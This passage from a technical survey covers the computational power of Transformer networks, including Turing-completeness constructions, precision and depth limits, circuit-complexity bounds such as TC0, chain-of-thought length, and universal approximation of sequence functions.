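Networks of this counting type cannot recognise palindromes (words that read the same backwards), even with a chain of thought, so arbitrary languages need a more powerful network. For each n, an automaton of size polynomial in n can do whatever such a network does on inputs of up to n letters. But an automaton that recognises palindromes of up to n letters has to remember the whole first half, which takes exponentially many states.

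A relative positional encoding, which adjusts the attention score between two tokens according to their positions, closes the gap. The proof uses the same encoding for every machine. For a token at position j, the encoding marks position i if a certain binary digit of j is 1. The network writes filler tokens until the binary digits of the current length list the positions of the a's in the input, then writes a marker and repeats the process for the next letter. For the input aab, the a's have the pattern 110, and the first suitable length is 22, which is 10110 in binary (the pattern begins after the first zero). The length then encodes the word as a number, which the counter machine can process.

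Reading the input this way is slow, since a 20-letter word needs more than two million filler tokens before the counter machine takes its first step. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, write that the construction needs exponentially many tokens and precision proportional to the Turing machine's running time. They also write that they know of no other completeness result for softmax in which the network does not grow.

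Experiments by Jiang and colleagues fit the division between counting and order. They trained LLaMA-style networks from scratch on five arithmetic tasks, including primes and greatest common divisors, with inputs of up to 100 tokens. On inputs of 201 to 300 tokens, networks without positional encodings scored at least 99.7% when the numbers were in unary, and networks with the relative encoding scored 100% when they were in binary. Without the relative encoding, accuracy on binary numbers was between 64% and 95% on the training lengths and zero on the longest inputs.

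### Models that grow with the logarithm of the run

Brösamle and Eckstein accept that the model must grow and ask how slowly it can. They keep ordinary softmax and round the intermediate values and the attention weights. For a Turing machine that stops within t steps, depth and width grow with log t and the number of parameters with (log t)³. The network writes a number of tokens proportional to the running time and the input length, so it avoids the slowdowns of the Post machine and the counter machine.

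Rounding has little effect here because the proof starts from a hard-attention network whose intermediate values are all −1, 0 or 1. The network stores each position in binary, with one digit per vector entry, so the width grows. The best attention score also stays well above the second best. In earlier constructions, this gap shrinks as the sequence lengthens, and imitating them with softmax would require weights that grow as a power of the length. Here the weights can grow more slowly than log t.

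The construction needs very little precision. A floating-point number consists of a mantissa, which holds its digits, and an exponent, which holds its order of magnitude. The mantissa can have a constant number of bits. For t steps, the exponent needs on the order of log log t bits for the attention weights and log log log t bits for the other values. For a million steps, log₂ t is about 20, so these come to a little over 4 bits and about 2 bits, before constants. An attention weight near one millionth, for example, is roughly 2⁻²⁰, and the number 20 fits into five bits. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a widely used 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They also find that rounding can break the earlier log-precision constructions at short context lengths, even with 32 bits.

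In a second version of the theorem, the model writes a segment of reasoning, summarises it and continues from the summary alone. The summary is sufficient if it contains the state and the tape. Depth and width then grow with the logarithm of the memory used, s, and the context grows with s itself, while the number of tokens remains proportional to the time, t. Li and Wang's window also grows only with memory, but their construction requires t·s tokens.

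Brösamle and Eckstein tested the two versions by training small Transformers to imitate a depth-first search on Sudokus. Small models reliably solved very hard puzzles with summaries, but models of the same size without summaries failed once the context passed a certain length. Larger models could handle longer contexts, whereas going from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, even though theories that rely on precision would suggest adding bits. This is decent evidence that it is better to let model size grow than precision, though it comes from one task.

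### How little one earlier token can matter

Qiao and colleagues also consider a single softmax network with exact arithmetic, which rules out rounding as the cause of failure. They show that on a long input, changing one token other than the last barely moves the output. For a network with L layers and an input x of n tokens, let F(x) be the vector of scores from which the network picks the next token. If x′ differs from x in one such token, then

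‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ C (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends on the network but not on the input.

The proof uses the fact that the vectors in such a network stay bounded, because the vocabulary is finite, attention takes averages, and rotary encodings only rotate. All attention scores therefore lie between −S and S for some fixed S, and no position among j visible ones can get a weight above e^(2S)/j. In the first layer, the changed token affects position j only through a weight of this size, so the change there is of order 1/j. In the second layer, position j averages over all the earlier positions, which have each changed a little. Their changes add up to about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j, or roughly ln j, and the weights again divide by j, so the change is of order (ln j)/j. Every further layer contributes another factor of ln j.

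For L = 2, the factor (ln n)/n falls by a factor of 500, from 0.0069 at 1,000 tokens to 0.000014 at a million. Qiao and colleagues show that the rate is the best possible, using a network that averages evenly in every layer and an input with a single a followed by b's.

However, the constant C can be huge. If attention scores range from −10 to 10, e^(2S) is about 485 million, and the bound does not limit a single weight until the input has more tokens than that. A trained network can use such scores to pick out one token among thousands, so the bound does not rule out anything today's models do at their current input lengths.

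A small change in the scores doesn't by itself cause a wrong answer. With exact arithmetic, a network that always picks the highest-scoring token can do so even when that token leads by only a billionth. Qiao and colleagues therefore add the condition that the network answers "with confidence" c, meaning that at every step the chosen token's score exceeds every other token's score by more than c.

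The expressions (A + 1) and (A * 1), where A is a long nest of zeros such as ((0 + 0) + 0), differ in one symbol but have the values 1 and 0. The two outputs must diverge at some point, and until then the contexts differ only in that symbol. A chain of thought doesn't help, because the tokens shared by both outputs only make the context longer. Once the bound on how much each score can change falls below c/2, a token that leads by c in one context must also lead in the other. So no fixed network can do arithmetic on expressions of every length with a fixed margin. The same is true of any task that has infinitely many inputs whose answer depends on few enough tokens.

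The margin matters in practice because models usually sample their outputs, and a token with a tiny lead is then chosen only slightly more often than its closest rival. For greedy decoding, Qiao and colleagues prove that training has zero probability of finding a network that succeeds at every length if the trained weights have a continuous distribution and the number of acceptable chains of thought per input grows more slowly than roughly the square root of the input's length. Two nearly identical inputs with different answers leave only a narrow band of suitable output biases, and the band narrows as the inputs get longer. A network outside the band may still be right up to any length of practical interest. It is unknown whether some network with exact arithmetic succeeds when neither condition applies.

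None of this contradicts Jiang and colleagues. Multiplying the scores by log n removes the fixed limit S, so a single position can keep most of the weight at any length, and a step function can turn an arbitrarily small difference into a large one. For the same reasons, the bound does not apply to hard attention. Brösamle and Eckstein's networks satisfy a bound of this kind, but longer runs use larger networks with a larger C.

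### Simulations that a network could learn

In 2021, Wei, Chen and Ma argued that a construction means little if no reasonable amount of data would lead to it, so they asked for approximations that can also be learned from a limited number of examples. For Turing machines that run for at most T steps, with T fixed in advance, they proved that the number of examples needs to grow only polynomially with log T and the size of the machine. The result does not show that gradient descent would find such an approximation.

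Recent work also requires a model trained on short inputs to remain correct on longer ones. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an idealised learner that sees every correct chain of thought up to some length and chooses the simplest Transformer that fits them. Earlier work proved that this learner generalises to longer inputs if a program in a small language called C-RASP can produce the chain of thought. Such programs count symbols and compare the counts, as in the parity example above.

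Kraus and colleagues prove that with a finite vocabulary and standard positional encodings, the chains of thought in this class solve only problems in TC0, which are those solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. This is the usual limit for a Transformer without chain of thought. Evaluating Boolean formulas is believed to be outside TC0. On any problem outside TC0, the idealised learner repeatedly fails on sufficiently longer inputs, however long its training examples are.

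This is consistent with the theorem that counting networks recognise every recursively enumerable language over one letter. A circuit family has a separate circuit for each input length, and over one letter there is only one string of each length, so each circuit can store the answer for its string.

Kraus and colleagues solve this problem with a vocabulary that grows with the input. They follow every input symbol with its own signpost, a token that occurs nowhere else in the input and serves as the address of a tape cell. These addresses replace the search by position. They also eliminate the search for the latest visit to a cell, the most delicate step in the original simulation, by having the chain of thought record changes to a cell instead of what the machine writes. If the recorded changes are 0 to 1, 1 to 0 and 0 to 1, there are two changes into 1 and one out of it, so the cell now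 holds 1. The network needs only the counts, not the order. With these two techniques, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, and the chain of thought is only a constant factor longer than the machine's run and its input.

An infinite vocabulary is impossible, but a model with a window of N tokens needs only about N/2 signposts. In experiments with 25-million-parameter networks trained on lengths of up to 30, recording changes was enough to solve parity at twice the training length, where an ordinary chain of thought failed. On a task that tracks permutations of five objects, networks with signposts worked at up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the change records improved this further. Using numbers as signposts in the prompt also generally helped three pretrained models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. There is still no guarantee that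 ordinary training will succeed.

### Memory outside the window

A deployed model has fixed precision and a fixed context window, and some program handles text that no longer fits in the window. Cui and colleagues show that this program determines the computational power of the whole system.

If the system replaces old text with a summary, it can recognise only regular languages, those a finite automaton can handle, because it retains only the content of the window, which has finitely many possible values. It cannot, for example, check whether the two halves of a string are equal for strings of every length. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of a million tokens, there are 10^5,000,000 possible contents, so the limit has no practical force. The limit does not apply to Brösamle and Eckstein's summaries, because their window grows with the memory needed.

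Another option is to keep the whole text outside the model and, at each step, show the model the first few tokens, delete the first one and append the output at the end. The text again acts as the queue of a Post machine. A window of two tokens is enough to simulate any Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input. The text never becomes longer than the input, because each step removes one token and adds at most one. If the model may add two tokens per step, the text can grow, and Cui and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such a system is Turing complete.

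The agents of Qiao and colleagues can read and edit a memory that stores the simulated Turing machine's tape, with the machine's state written next to the symbol under the head. In each cycle, one Transformer determines whether to stop, a simple tool extracts the few symbols around the head, a second Transformer looks up the transition, and another tool writes the result back. The Transformers have fixed precision, and their size depends only on the simulated machine. The agent needs at most one more cycle than the machine takes steps. A single network with two prompts could replace the two Transformers.

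In this proof the Transformers do no more than a finite lookup table could, while the tools and the memory handle everything that grows. Cui and colleagues point out that any system that can run Python programs is Turing complete, whatever model it uses. The theorem therefore shows that fixed precision doesn't prevent Turing completeness when the memory is outside the Transformer, but it shows very little about what the Transformer itself can do.

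Qiao and colleagues compared the two set-ups on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. The single model had one response in which to reason and answer. The agent chose one operation at a time, computed it and replaced it with the result in the stored expression. At 30 operators the agent was ahead by 23 percentage points with Llama3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air. On short expressions it sometimes did no better than the single model, or did worse, because each extra call can fail. With GLM4.5-air, the agent reduced mathematical errors from 341 to 126 but increased badly formatted or truncated outputs from 11 to 90. The theorems apply at much greater lengths, so the experiment is evidence for working step by step with a stored expression, not for the impossibility proofs.

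The table compares the results. "Window" means the network can attend to the whole input and everything it has written, unless the entry gives a smaller size.

| Result | Attention | What grows with the input or the run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | Precision, window | Turing complete |
| *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* | Hard | Window (with memory used), positional encoding | Turing complete |
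| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax, scores times log n | Precision, window | Turing complete; general languages need a relative encoding |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Depth, width, exponent bits, window (with memory used if the model summarises) | Any Turing machine up to a chosen bound on time or memory |
| Kraus and colleagues, signposts | Softmax | Vocabulary, window | Turing complete and learnable by an idealised learner |
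| Kraus and colleagues, finite vocabulary | Softmax | Window | At most TC0 if the learner must generalise to longer inputs |
| Qiao and colleagues, exact arithmetic | Softmax | Window | No arithmetic at every length with a fixed margin |
| Qiao and colleagues, fixed precision | Softmax | Window | No arithmetic at every length |
| Cui and colleagues, summaries | Any | Nothing | At most regular languages |
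| Cui and colleagues, text as a queue | Any | Text outside the window, up to the input length | Turing machines with memory proportional to the input |
| Qiao and colleagues, agents | Softmax | External memory | Turing complete |

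## What a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass

The Turing machine simulations described so far run a network many times. In a single pass, the number of layers limits how often tokens can exchange information. Circuit complexity covers this kind of wide but shallow computation, and classifies problems by the size and depth of the circuits that solve them.

### Circuits that can count

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which computes one bit from its input bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Adding constant inputs can give it any other threshold. For example, with four input bits and three constant 1s, the gate needs four 1s among its seven inputs, so it outputs 1 if at least one of the four bits is 1.

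The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Take the parity of four bits. Let T₁ be a gate that outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1, T₂ if at least two are, and so on. The number of ones is odd if it is exactly one or exactly three, so the circuit is

(T₁ AND NOT T₂) OR (T₃ AND NOT T₄).

For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the first three threshold gates output 1 and the fourth outputs 0. The circuit then computes (1 AND 0) OR (1 AND 1) = 1, which means the number of 1s is odd. For N bits, the circuit needs N threshold gates and about N others, but it always has four layers, in the order threshold, NOT, AND, OR.

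TC0 contains the problems that circuits with majority gates can solve when their depth stays constant and their size grows no faster than some power of N. AC0 is the corresponding class without majority gates. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that parity, which is in TC0, is not in AC0, so majority gates let constant-depth circuits of this size solve more problems.

If nothing restricts how the circuits are chosen, a family with one circuit per input length can solve undecidable problems, because the Nth circuit can have the answer to whether the Nth Turing machine halts hard-wired into it. Theorists therefore usually require uniformity, which means that a simple procedure must generate the circuit for every length.

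### Turning a layer into a circuit

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a Transformer with fixed depth and log precision can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. The proof assumes that each token's vector fits into c log₂ N bits, for some constant c. Such a vector has only N^c possible values, so a lookup table with N^c rows can represent any function of it. As a circuit, the table has one AND gate per row to recognise the row's bit pattern and one OR gate per output bit to combine the rows where that bit is 1. Including the NOT gates, the circuit has depth three.

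One attention head and the feed-forward step then take five stages:

1. For every pair of tokens, a table turns the two vectors into an unnormalised attention weight.
2. For every token, a circuit adds up its N weights.
3. A table divides each weight by this total and multiplies the result by the other token's value.
4. A circuit adds up the N weighted values.
5. A table applies the feed-forward step and the residual connection.

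The tables need only AND, OR and NOT gates. Each of the two sums combines N numbers, which is too many for a table of polynomial size, so the circuit uses majority gates to add them in some constant depth s. The circuit processes all heads and tokens in parallel, so a layer has depth 9 + 2s, and D layers with the initial embedding have depth 3 + (9 + 2s)D. This depth does not depend on the input length N, although a longer input needs a larger circuit.

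The circuits are polynomial in size but far too large to be practical. With N around 1,000 and c = 2, a vector has 20 bits, so the table for a single pair of tokens has 2⁴⁰ rows, about a trillion. The proof uses such tables because the score function and feed-forward step can be arbitrary. To make the circuits uniform, Merrill and Sabharwal also require these functions to be computable in logarithmic memory, so that a Turing machine with logarithmic memory can write out the circuit for each N.

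*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that the TC0 bound still holds for softmax Transformers whose numbers have polynomially many bits, and under a stricter form of uniformity. Tables would be exponentially large at this precision, so the proof uses known TC0 circuits for multiplication, division and long sums, and computes exponentials from the first terms of their Taylor series. For average-hard attention without layer normalisation, the proof needs no rounding. If the network stores every fraction as a pair of integers, each layer lengthens these integers by a factor of at most about N. After D layers, they have on the order of N^D times as many bits as the positional encoding, a factor that is polynomial in N because D is fixed.

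Even with exact arithmetic, therefore, such a network cannot compute anything outside TC0 in one pass. The Turing completeness that Pérez and colleagues proved depends on unlimited output steps as well as exact arithmetic.

### Limits that rest on an unproved assumption

To list the tasks this bound rules out, we need to know which problems lie outside TC0, and complexity theory has few proofs of this. The classes in the table all contain TC0, and each contains the one above it. The last column gives one of the hardest problems in each class.

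| Class | Resources | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Circuits of two-input gates, with depth growing as log N | Is a Boolean formula without variables true? |
| L | Memory growing as log N | Does a path connect two points of an undirected graph? |
| NL | The same memory, for a machine that may guess | Does a path lead from one point of a directed graph to another? |
| P | Time growing as a power of N | Is a set of facts and if–then rules consistent? |
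| NP | Solutions that one can check in such a time | Can some choice of its variables make a Boolean formula true? |

If TC0 differs from NC1, as theorists often assume, then no fixed-depth Transformer can solve any of these problems at every input length. If TC0 were equal to NC1 but smaller than P, this limit would apply only to the problems further down. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026 that even the question of whether TC0 equals P is open.

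The boundary may be close to easy tasks. A softmax Transformer can check that the brackets match in (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1), but working out whether the formula is true is the NC1 problem. Chiang points out that regular languages split in the same way. An average-hard Transformer with suitable positional encodings can recognise some of them, including parity. The rest, such as tracking how a sequence of moves rearranges five objects, are as hard as anything in NC1.

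At least one limit needs no unproven assumption. Transformers cannot compute the permanent of a matrix in one pass. The permanent is a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs, and Merrill and Sabharwal cite a proof by Allender that it is outside TC0 under the strict form of uniformity. Their own bound on transformers used a looser form, so they still needed an assumption to rule out the permanent. Chiang's bound uses the strict form, so together with Allender's proof it rules out the permanent without that assumption.

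These limits are asymptotic, and Merrill and Sabharwal accept that a Transformer may solve such problems easily when N is small. They also speculate that any architecture as parallel as the Transformer will have similar limits. If so, the parallelism that makes these models quick to train would also restrict what they can compute in one pass.

### An early limit for hard attention

Limits without assumptions are easier to prove for weaker kinds of attention. Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020) showed that no Transformer whose heads each look at a single position can compute parity, or check that brackets match, for inputs of every length.

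Hahn fixes a small share of the input symbols, one layer at a time, so that they get the highest attention scores and the heads attend to almost nothing else. At the end, say 90% of the symbols can still be free, but the output depends on only a bounded number of them, however long the input is. On a long enough input, some free bit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity, so the network is wrong on one of the two strings.

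Hahn's argument does not apply to tasks that a few symbols can settle. For example, a head can find a single zero, which shows that a string does not consist only of ones. The argument also does not apply to heads that average over many positions, because they can measure the share of ones. Parity is in TC0, so Hahn's result is a limit of single-position attention, not of Transformers in general.

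### Repeated halving

The TC0 bound applies to transformers of constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, let depth grow with log₂ N and prove that this is enough to recognise every regular language and to decide whether a path connects two points of a graph.

A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time, but processing N symbols doesn't have to take N sequential steps. Each symbol can be treated as a function that maps the automaton's old state to its new one. These functions can be combined in any grouping, as long as their order stays the same, so neighbouring pairs can be merged simultaneously.

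Suppose a ball is under one of three cups. The symbol a swaps cups 1 and 2, and b swaps cups 2 and 3. Write a as 213, meaning that a ball under cup 1 goes to cup 2, one under cup 2 goes to cup 1, and one under cup 3 stays. Then b is 132, and "a, then b" is 312. For the string abaababa, the functions merge like this:

| Round | Functions |
|---|---|
| Start | 213, 132, 213, 213, 132, 213, 132, 213 |
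| 1 | 312, 123, 231, 231 |
| 2 | 312, 312 |
| 3 | 231 |

The tree takes three rounds instead of eight steps, and its result covers every starting position. For example, a ball that started under cup 1 ends up under cup 2. Networks of fixed depth can also handle three cups, so this case is only an illustration. With five objects the problem is in the hard group, but the tree works the same way.

In the Transformer, tokens hold the functions. In each round, every active token fetches the function held by the previous active token, and the feed-forward step looks up the combination of the two in a table. The table has a fixed size because a finite automaton has only finitely many such functions. Every second active token then becomes inactive. The Transformer selects these tokens by counting the active tokens up to each active token's position and computing the remainder after division by 2.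 This selection takes up most of the layers.

A block of eight layers, repeated once per round and followed by nine final layers, is enough, with the same weights at every length. If the layers can differ from one another and depend on the length, 4 log₂ N + 5 layers suffice, with the logarithm rounded up. This gives 85 layers for a million symbols but 17 for eight symbols, so the method saves nothing on short strings. The proof assumes average-hard attention and a layer normalisation that can select parts of the vector.

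### From layers to input lengths

The formula also gives an input length that a given depth can handle. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers, as in a small LLaMA model, are enough for strings of up to 107 tokens and graphs with up to 128 vertices. With 80 layers, as in LLaMA 3.1 70B, the figures are about 440,000 tokens and 2.1 billion vertices.

The figures for strings omit a rounding step. The number of rounds has to be whole, so 32 layers allow six rounds, enough for 64 tokens, and 80 layers allow eighteen, enough for 262,144. Either way, these are lengths the construction can handle, and a better one might handle longer strings with the same depth.

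The figures for graphs are less useful than they look, because the method needs a separate padding token for every triple of vertices. Padding tokens are blank symbols at the end of the input that give the network room to compute. The method first records which vertices are joined by an edge, then which can be reached within two edges, then four, then eight, doubling the distance in each round. Vertex j can be reached from vertex i within eight edges if some vertex k can be reached from i within four edges and j can be reached from k within four. The network checks all choices of k in parallel, using one token for each triple (i, k, j).

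A graph with n vertices takes n² tokens for its table of edges and n³ padding tokens. With 128 vertices, the total is 2.1 million tokens. With 2.1 billion vertices, the padding alone would be about 10²⁸ tokens, so the limit is the number of tokens rather than the 80 layers.

### Depth against width in training

Widening a Transformer does not have the same effect as deepening it. At fixed depth, a Transformer whose vectors or padding grow as a power of N still solves only problems in TC0, provided its weights can be computed in logarithmic memory. To solve problems that theorists believe lie outside TC0, its width would have to grow faster than any power of N, unless that belief is wrong.

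Merrill and Sabharwal tested this on the task with five objects, using only the 60 rearrangements made by an even number of swaps. They trained ordinary Transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. For each depth and width, they recorded the last position at which the best of several runs was still at least 95% accurate.

At a width of 512, between 6 and 24 layers, the length n that a network could handle followed the line

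depth = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

with an r² of 0.93. Doubling the length therefore took about five more layers, which is close to the four in the more economical construction. On this line, 24 layers reach about 310 tokens. With six layers, doubling the width added only about seven tokens, from roughly 23 at width 512 to 30 at width 1,024.

This is good evidence that training can find solutions with about the predicted depth, which the theorem doesn't guarantee, but it doesn't show that the networks build the same tree. The width result comes from only four widths, all at six layers, so the exponential growth the authors infer from it is less certain than the contrast with depth.

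### A ladder of chain-of-thought lengths

A Transformer can also get more sequential steps by writing intermediate tokens. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* measures how much computational power decoders with log precision gain from chains of different lengths.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the decoder can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| About log N | Still at most TC0 |
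| About N | All regular languages; nothing that needs much more than N² time |
| About N² | Also paths in directed graphs |
| A power of N | Exactly P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The paper's upper bound for log N tokens was slightly above TC0, but later work lowered it to TC0. Few chains of this length are possible. If the vocabulary has two tokens and N is a million, there are about 2²⁰ possible chains of 20 tokens, or roughly a million. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the network would have written.

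The decoder can record the automaton's state after each input symbol by writing N tokens, and with more tokens it can simulate a Turing machine at one step per token. An ordinary computer can run the decoder in roughly (N + t)² time for t written tokens, because attention compares pairs of tokens. A decoder that writes a chain whose length is a power of N can therefore solve only problems in P. The simulations rely on the changes to the usual architecture mentioned earlier, such as average-hard attention, but the upper bounds hold without them.

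Recognizing a regular language takes far fewer sequential steps with added depth than with a chain of thought. On a million symbols, the tree needs 85 layers in a single pass, while the decoder that writes down every state needs a million passes. A shorter chain might be enough, but one of logarithmic length would not be unless TC0 equals NC1. Depth does not have this advantage for every problem in P. Checking whether facts and if–then rules are consistent seems to need long sequences of dependent steps, and even a depth of (log N)¹⁰ would not be enough unless every problem in P has a fast parallel algorithm.

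### One more layer always helps

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves, without any unproved assumption, that 33 layers can compute something that 32 cannot, which the results above do not show. The proof applies to softmax decoders that have fixed precision and no positional encodings, and that round every number except the sums inside attention.

C-RASP is a counting language that also appears in Kraus and colleagues' work. Yang and colleagues show that a transformer with k layers can recognise exactly what a C-RASP program can with k nested levels of counting. Checking that brackets match takes two levels. The program compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to each position, then counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. For the brackets to match, that count must be zero and the total numbers of opening and closing brackets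 must be equal.

The proof that an extra layer adds power uses strings of alternating blocks of a's and b's. The string aabba has three blocks: aa, bb and a. A network with k + 1 layers can recognise the strings that start with a and have exactly k + 1 blocks, but no network with k layers can.

In the proof, Yang and colleagues draw a string as a path on a grid that goes one step right for every a and one step up for every b. A comparison of counts, such as "at most twice as many a's as b's", corresponds to a straight line across this grid. Any large enough rectangle contains a smaller one, still as large as needed, that none of the lines crosses. Yang and colleagues fix the start and end of the string so that its free middle part stays inside the smaller rectangle. Each comparison at the innermost level then has the same result throughout the middle, so these comparisons are redundant there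 and the program can be written with one fewer level.

Repeating this leaves a program with one level, which can count the letters in the middle but cannot detect their order. It must therefore give the same answer for two strings with the same letters, one with b's before a's in the middle and the other with a's before b's. But the fixed parts give one string k + 1 blocks and the other k + 3, so the answer is wrong for one of them.

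Yang and colleagues trained networks to predict, after each symbol, whether the string could end there. This task is easier because the input never has too many blocks, and in theory k layers suffice for k + 2 blocks but not for k + 3. The networks were trained on strings of 201 to 250 symbols and tested on longer ones, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. With the theoretical minimum number of layers, accuracy was at least 95% for 3 to 11 blocks and 62% for 12. With one layer fewer, it was between 22% and 77%.

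The result depends on the positional information available to the network. If each token could look up its predecessor, a few layers could handle any number of blocks by marking every change of letter and counting the marks. Presumably for this reason, the theorem also holds for several common positional encodings only with a different family of strings. With these encodings, the authors expect failures to appear in practice only on extremely long inputs.

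### Which design choices matter

TC0 is an upper limit, and an ordinary Transformer probably can't reach all of it. Attention compares N² pairs of tokens, while a circuit in TC0 may have N³ or N¹⁰ gates. Padding the input with extra tokens removes this obstacle, because each gate can have its own token and the positional encodings can encode the wiring.

In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) compare transformer designs by determining exactly which problems each can solve with padding. The amount of padding can grow as any power of N, and the network can vary with the input length as long as a Turing machine with logarithmic memory can construct it.

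| Design choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Softmax or average-hard attention | None |
| Wider vectors | None, once each vector has on the order of log N bits |
| Logarithmic instead of constant precision | TC0 instead of AC0 |
| More than logarithmic precision | None |
| Depth growing as a power of log N | Problems with circuits of that depth |
| Repeating one block or using separate layers | None, at such depths |

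The vectors do not need to be large. Distinguishing a million positions takes about 20 bits, and a vector of 512 16-bit numbers has 8,192. But in a fixed-depth network, adding more entries of the same kind cannot make up for low precision. If a sum stops at the largest number its format can hold, the network can no longer distinguish 3,000 ones from 30,000.

The definition of constant precision therefore matters. Svete and colleagues also limit the precision of the sums inside attention, and their networks cannot take a majority vote over a long input. Yang and colleagues use a fixed number of bits for all other numbers but leave these sums unrounded, which lets their networks compute the majority.

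The equivalence of softmax and average-hard attention also assumes that the softmax network can sharpen its scores as the input gets longer. It is not known whether a softmax network with the same weights and scaling at all lengths can imitate average-hard attention.

It is also not known how much padding a particular problem needs. Svete and colleagues conjecture that without padding, Transformers whose vectors have on the order of log N bits cannot solve some problems in TC0. A proof would probably have to show that for any given power of N, some problem in TC0 needs circuits larger than that, which is itself an open question.

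## Approximating any continuous function on sequences

The limits on a single pass apply when depth stays fixed, or grows slowly, as the input gets longer. Yun and colleagues instead fix the input length and let the network have as many layers as it needs. Turing machines and circuits work on symbols, but a Transformer's layers work on vectors of real numbers, so Yun and colleagues ask which functions from N vectors to N vectors a Transformer can approximate. Mathematicians proved around 1989 that an ordinary feed-forward network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, if the layer is wide enough. A Transformer is more constrained, because it applies the same weights to every token, and its tokens interact only through scores for pairs of tokens.

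### The two theorems

Let f be a function that takes N tokens, each a vector of d real numbers, and returns N such vectors. The first theorem covers every f that is continuous, permutation equivariant and zero outside some bounded region (compact support). For any such f, tolerance ε > 0 and finite p ≥ 1, there is a softmax Transformer g without positional encodings whose distance d_p from f, defined below, is at most ε. Each layer of g has two heads with m = 1 and a feed-forward step with four hidden units. These sizes do not depend on N, d or ε, while the number of layers grows exponentially.

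The second theorem does not require f to be permutation equivariant. If the network also has trainable positional encodings, layers of the same size can approximate any continuous f on a compact domain, such as all inputs with entries from 0 to 1. "Trainable" means that the encodings can be chosen in the proof along with the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that such a theorem does not cover inputs outside the domain or longer contexts.

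### What the distance overlooks

The distance between two functions is

d_p(f, g) = (∫ ‖f(X) − g(X)‖ₚᵖ dX)^(1/p)

where ‖·‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute differences over all entries. Because the integral runs over all inputs, the weight of an error depends on the volume of the region where it occurs. Suppose g is wrong by 1 in a single entry on a region with a volume of one millionth, and exact everywhere else. The distance is then 0.000001 for p = 1 and 0.001 for p = 2. The supremum distance, which is the largest error anywhere, would be 1.

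*Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that Transformers are not universal approximators in the supremum distance if their relative positional encodings change only the attention scores, as they do in many models. If all the input tokens are equal, each head averages identical values with weights that sum to one, so every token gets the same output, no matter how deep the network is. Such a network cannot return a large number for the first token and zero for the rest. But inputs whose tokens are all equal have no volume, so the argument does not rule out approximation in the distance d_p, which is an integral over inputs. To avoid the problem, Luo and colleagues multiply the attention weights by learned factors that depend on the distance between tokens, so that the weights no longer sum to one. On two artificial tasks that depend on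 position, networks with this change succeeded where those with the usual relative encodings failed.

### Why a token's code must depend on its context

Yun and colleagues use the sentences "I am happy" and "I am Bob" to illustrate the main difficulty. The target function may require a different output for "I" in each. A feed-forward step processes each token alone, so if both occurrences of "I" have the same vector after the last attention step, they get the same output. Attention therefore has to give "I" a different code in each sentence.

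A contextual mapping does this for every token at once. It takes a finite set of sequences and assigns a number to each token such that

- the N numbers within a sequence are all different;
- two different sequences have no number in common.

Each number then identifies both the token and the whole sequence around it. A network without positional encodings is permutation equivariant, so it can meet the second condition only for sequences that are not reorderings of each other.

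Averaging the tokens is not enough. Changing a single word changes the average, but several changes can cancel out. For example, 1 and 4 have the same average as 2 and 3.

### From a continuous function to a finite table

The proof first replaces f by a function with finitely many values. It assumes that f is zero unless all entries are between 0 and 1, which rescaling can always achieve. Cutting this range into intervals of length δ divides the space of inputs into (1/δ)^(dN) cubes. For two tokens of one number each and δ = 1/4, these are 16 squares. On each cube, the proof replaces f by its value at the centre. Since f is continuous and zero outside a bounded region, a small enough δ keeps the error below ε/3. The new function is still permutation equivariant, because reordering the tokens turns the centre of one cube into the centre of another.

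The network must then identify which cube contains the input. For this part of the proof, Yun and colleagues use average-hard attention and feed-forward layers whose nonlinearity may be discontinuous, and they replace these with standard components at the end. Each interval of each coordinate has its own feed-forward layer, which rounds an entry in that interval down to the interval's lower end. With δ = 1/4, 0.3 becomes 0.25. Another layer replaces entries outside the range with a large negative number. During this stage the attention layers output zero and so have no effect.

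The heads have m = 1, so the network must also turn each rounded vector into a single number. It multiplies the entries by 1, 1/δ, 1/δ² and so on, then adds the results, so the entries act like digits. For d = 2 and δ = 1/4, the vector (1/4, 1/2) becomes 1/4 + 4 × 1/2 = 2.25, and no other rounded vector gives 2.25. For d = 1, the number is the entry itself.

### The selective shift

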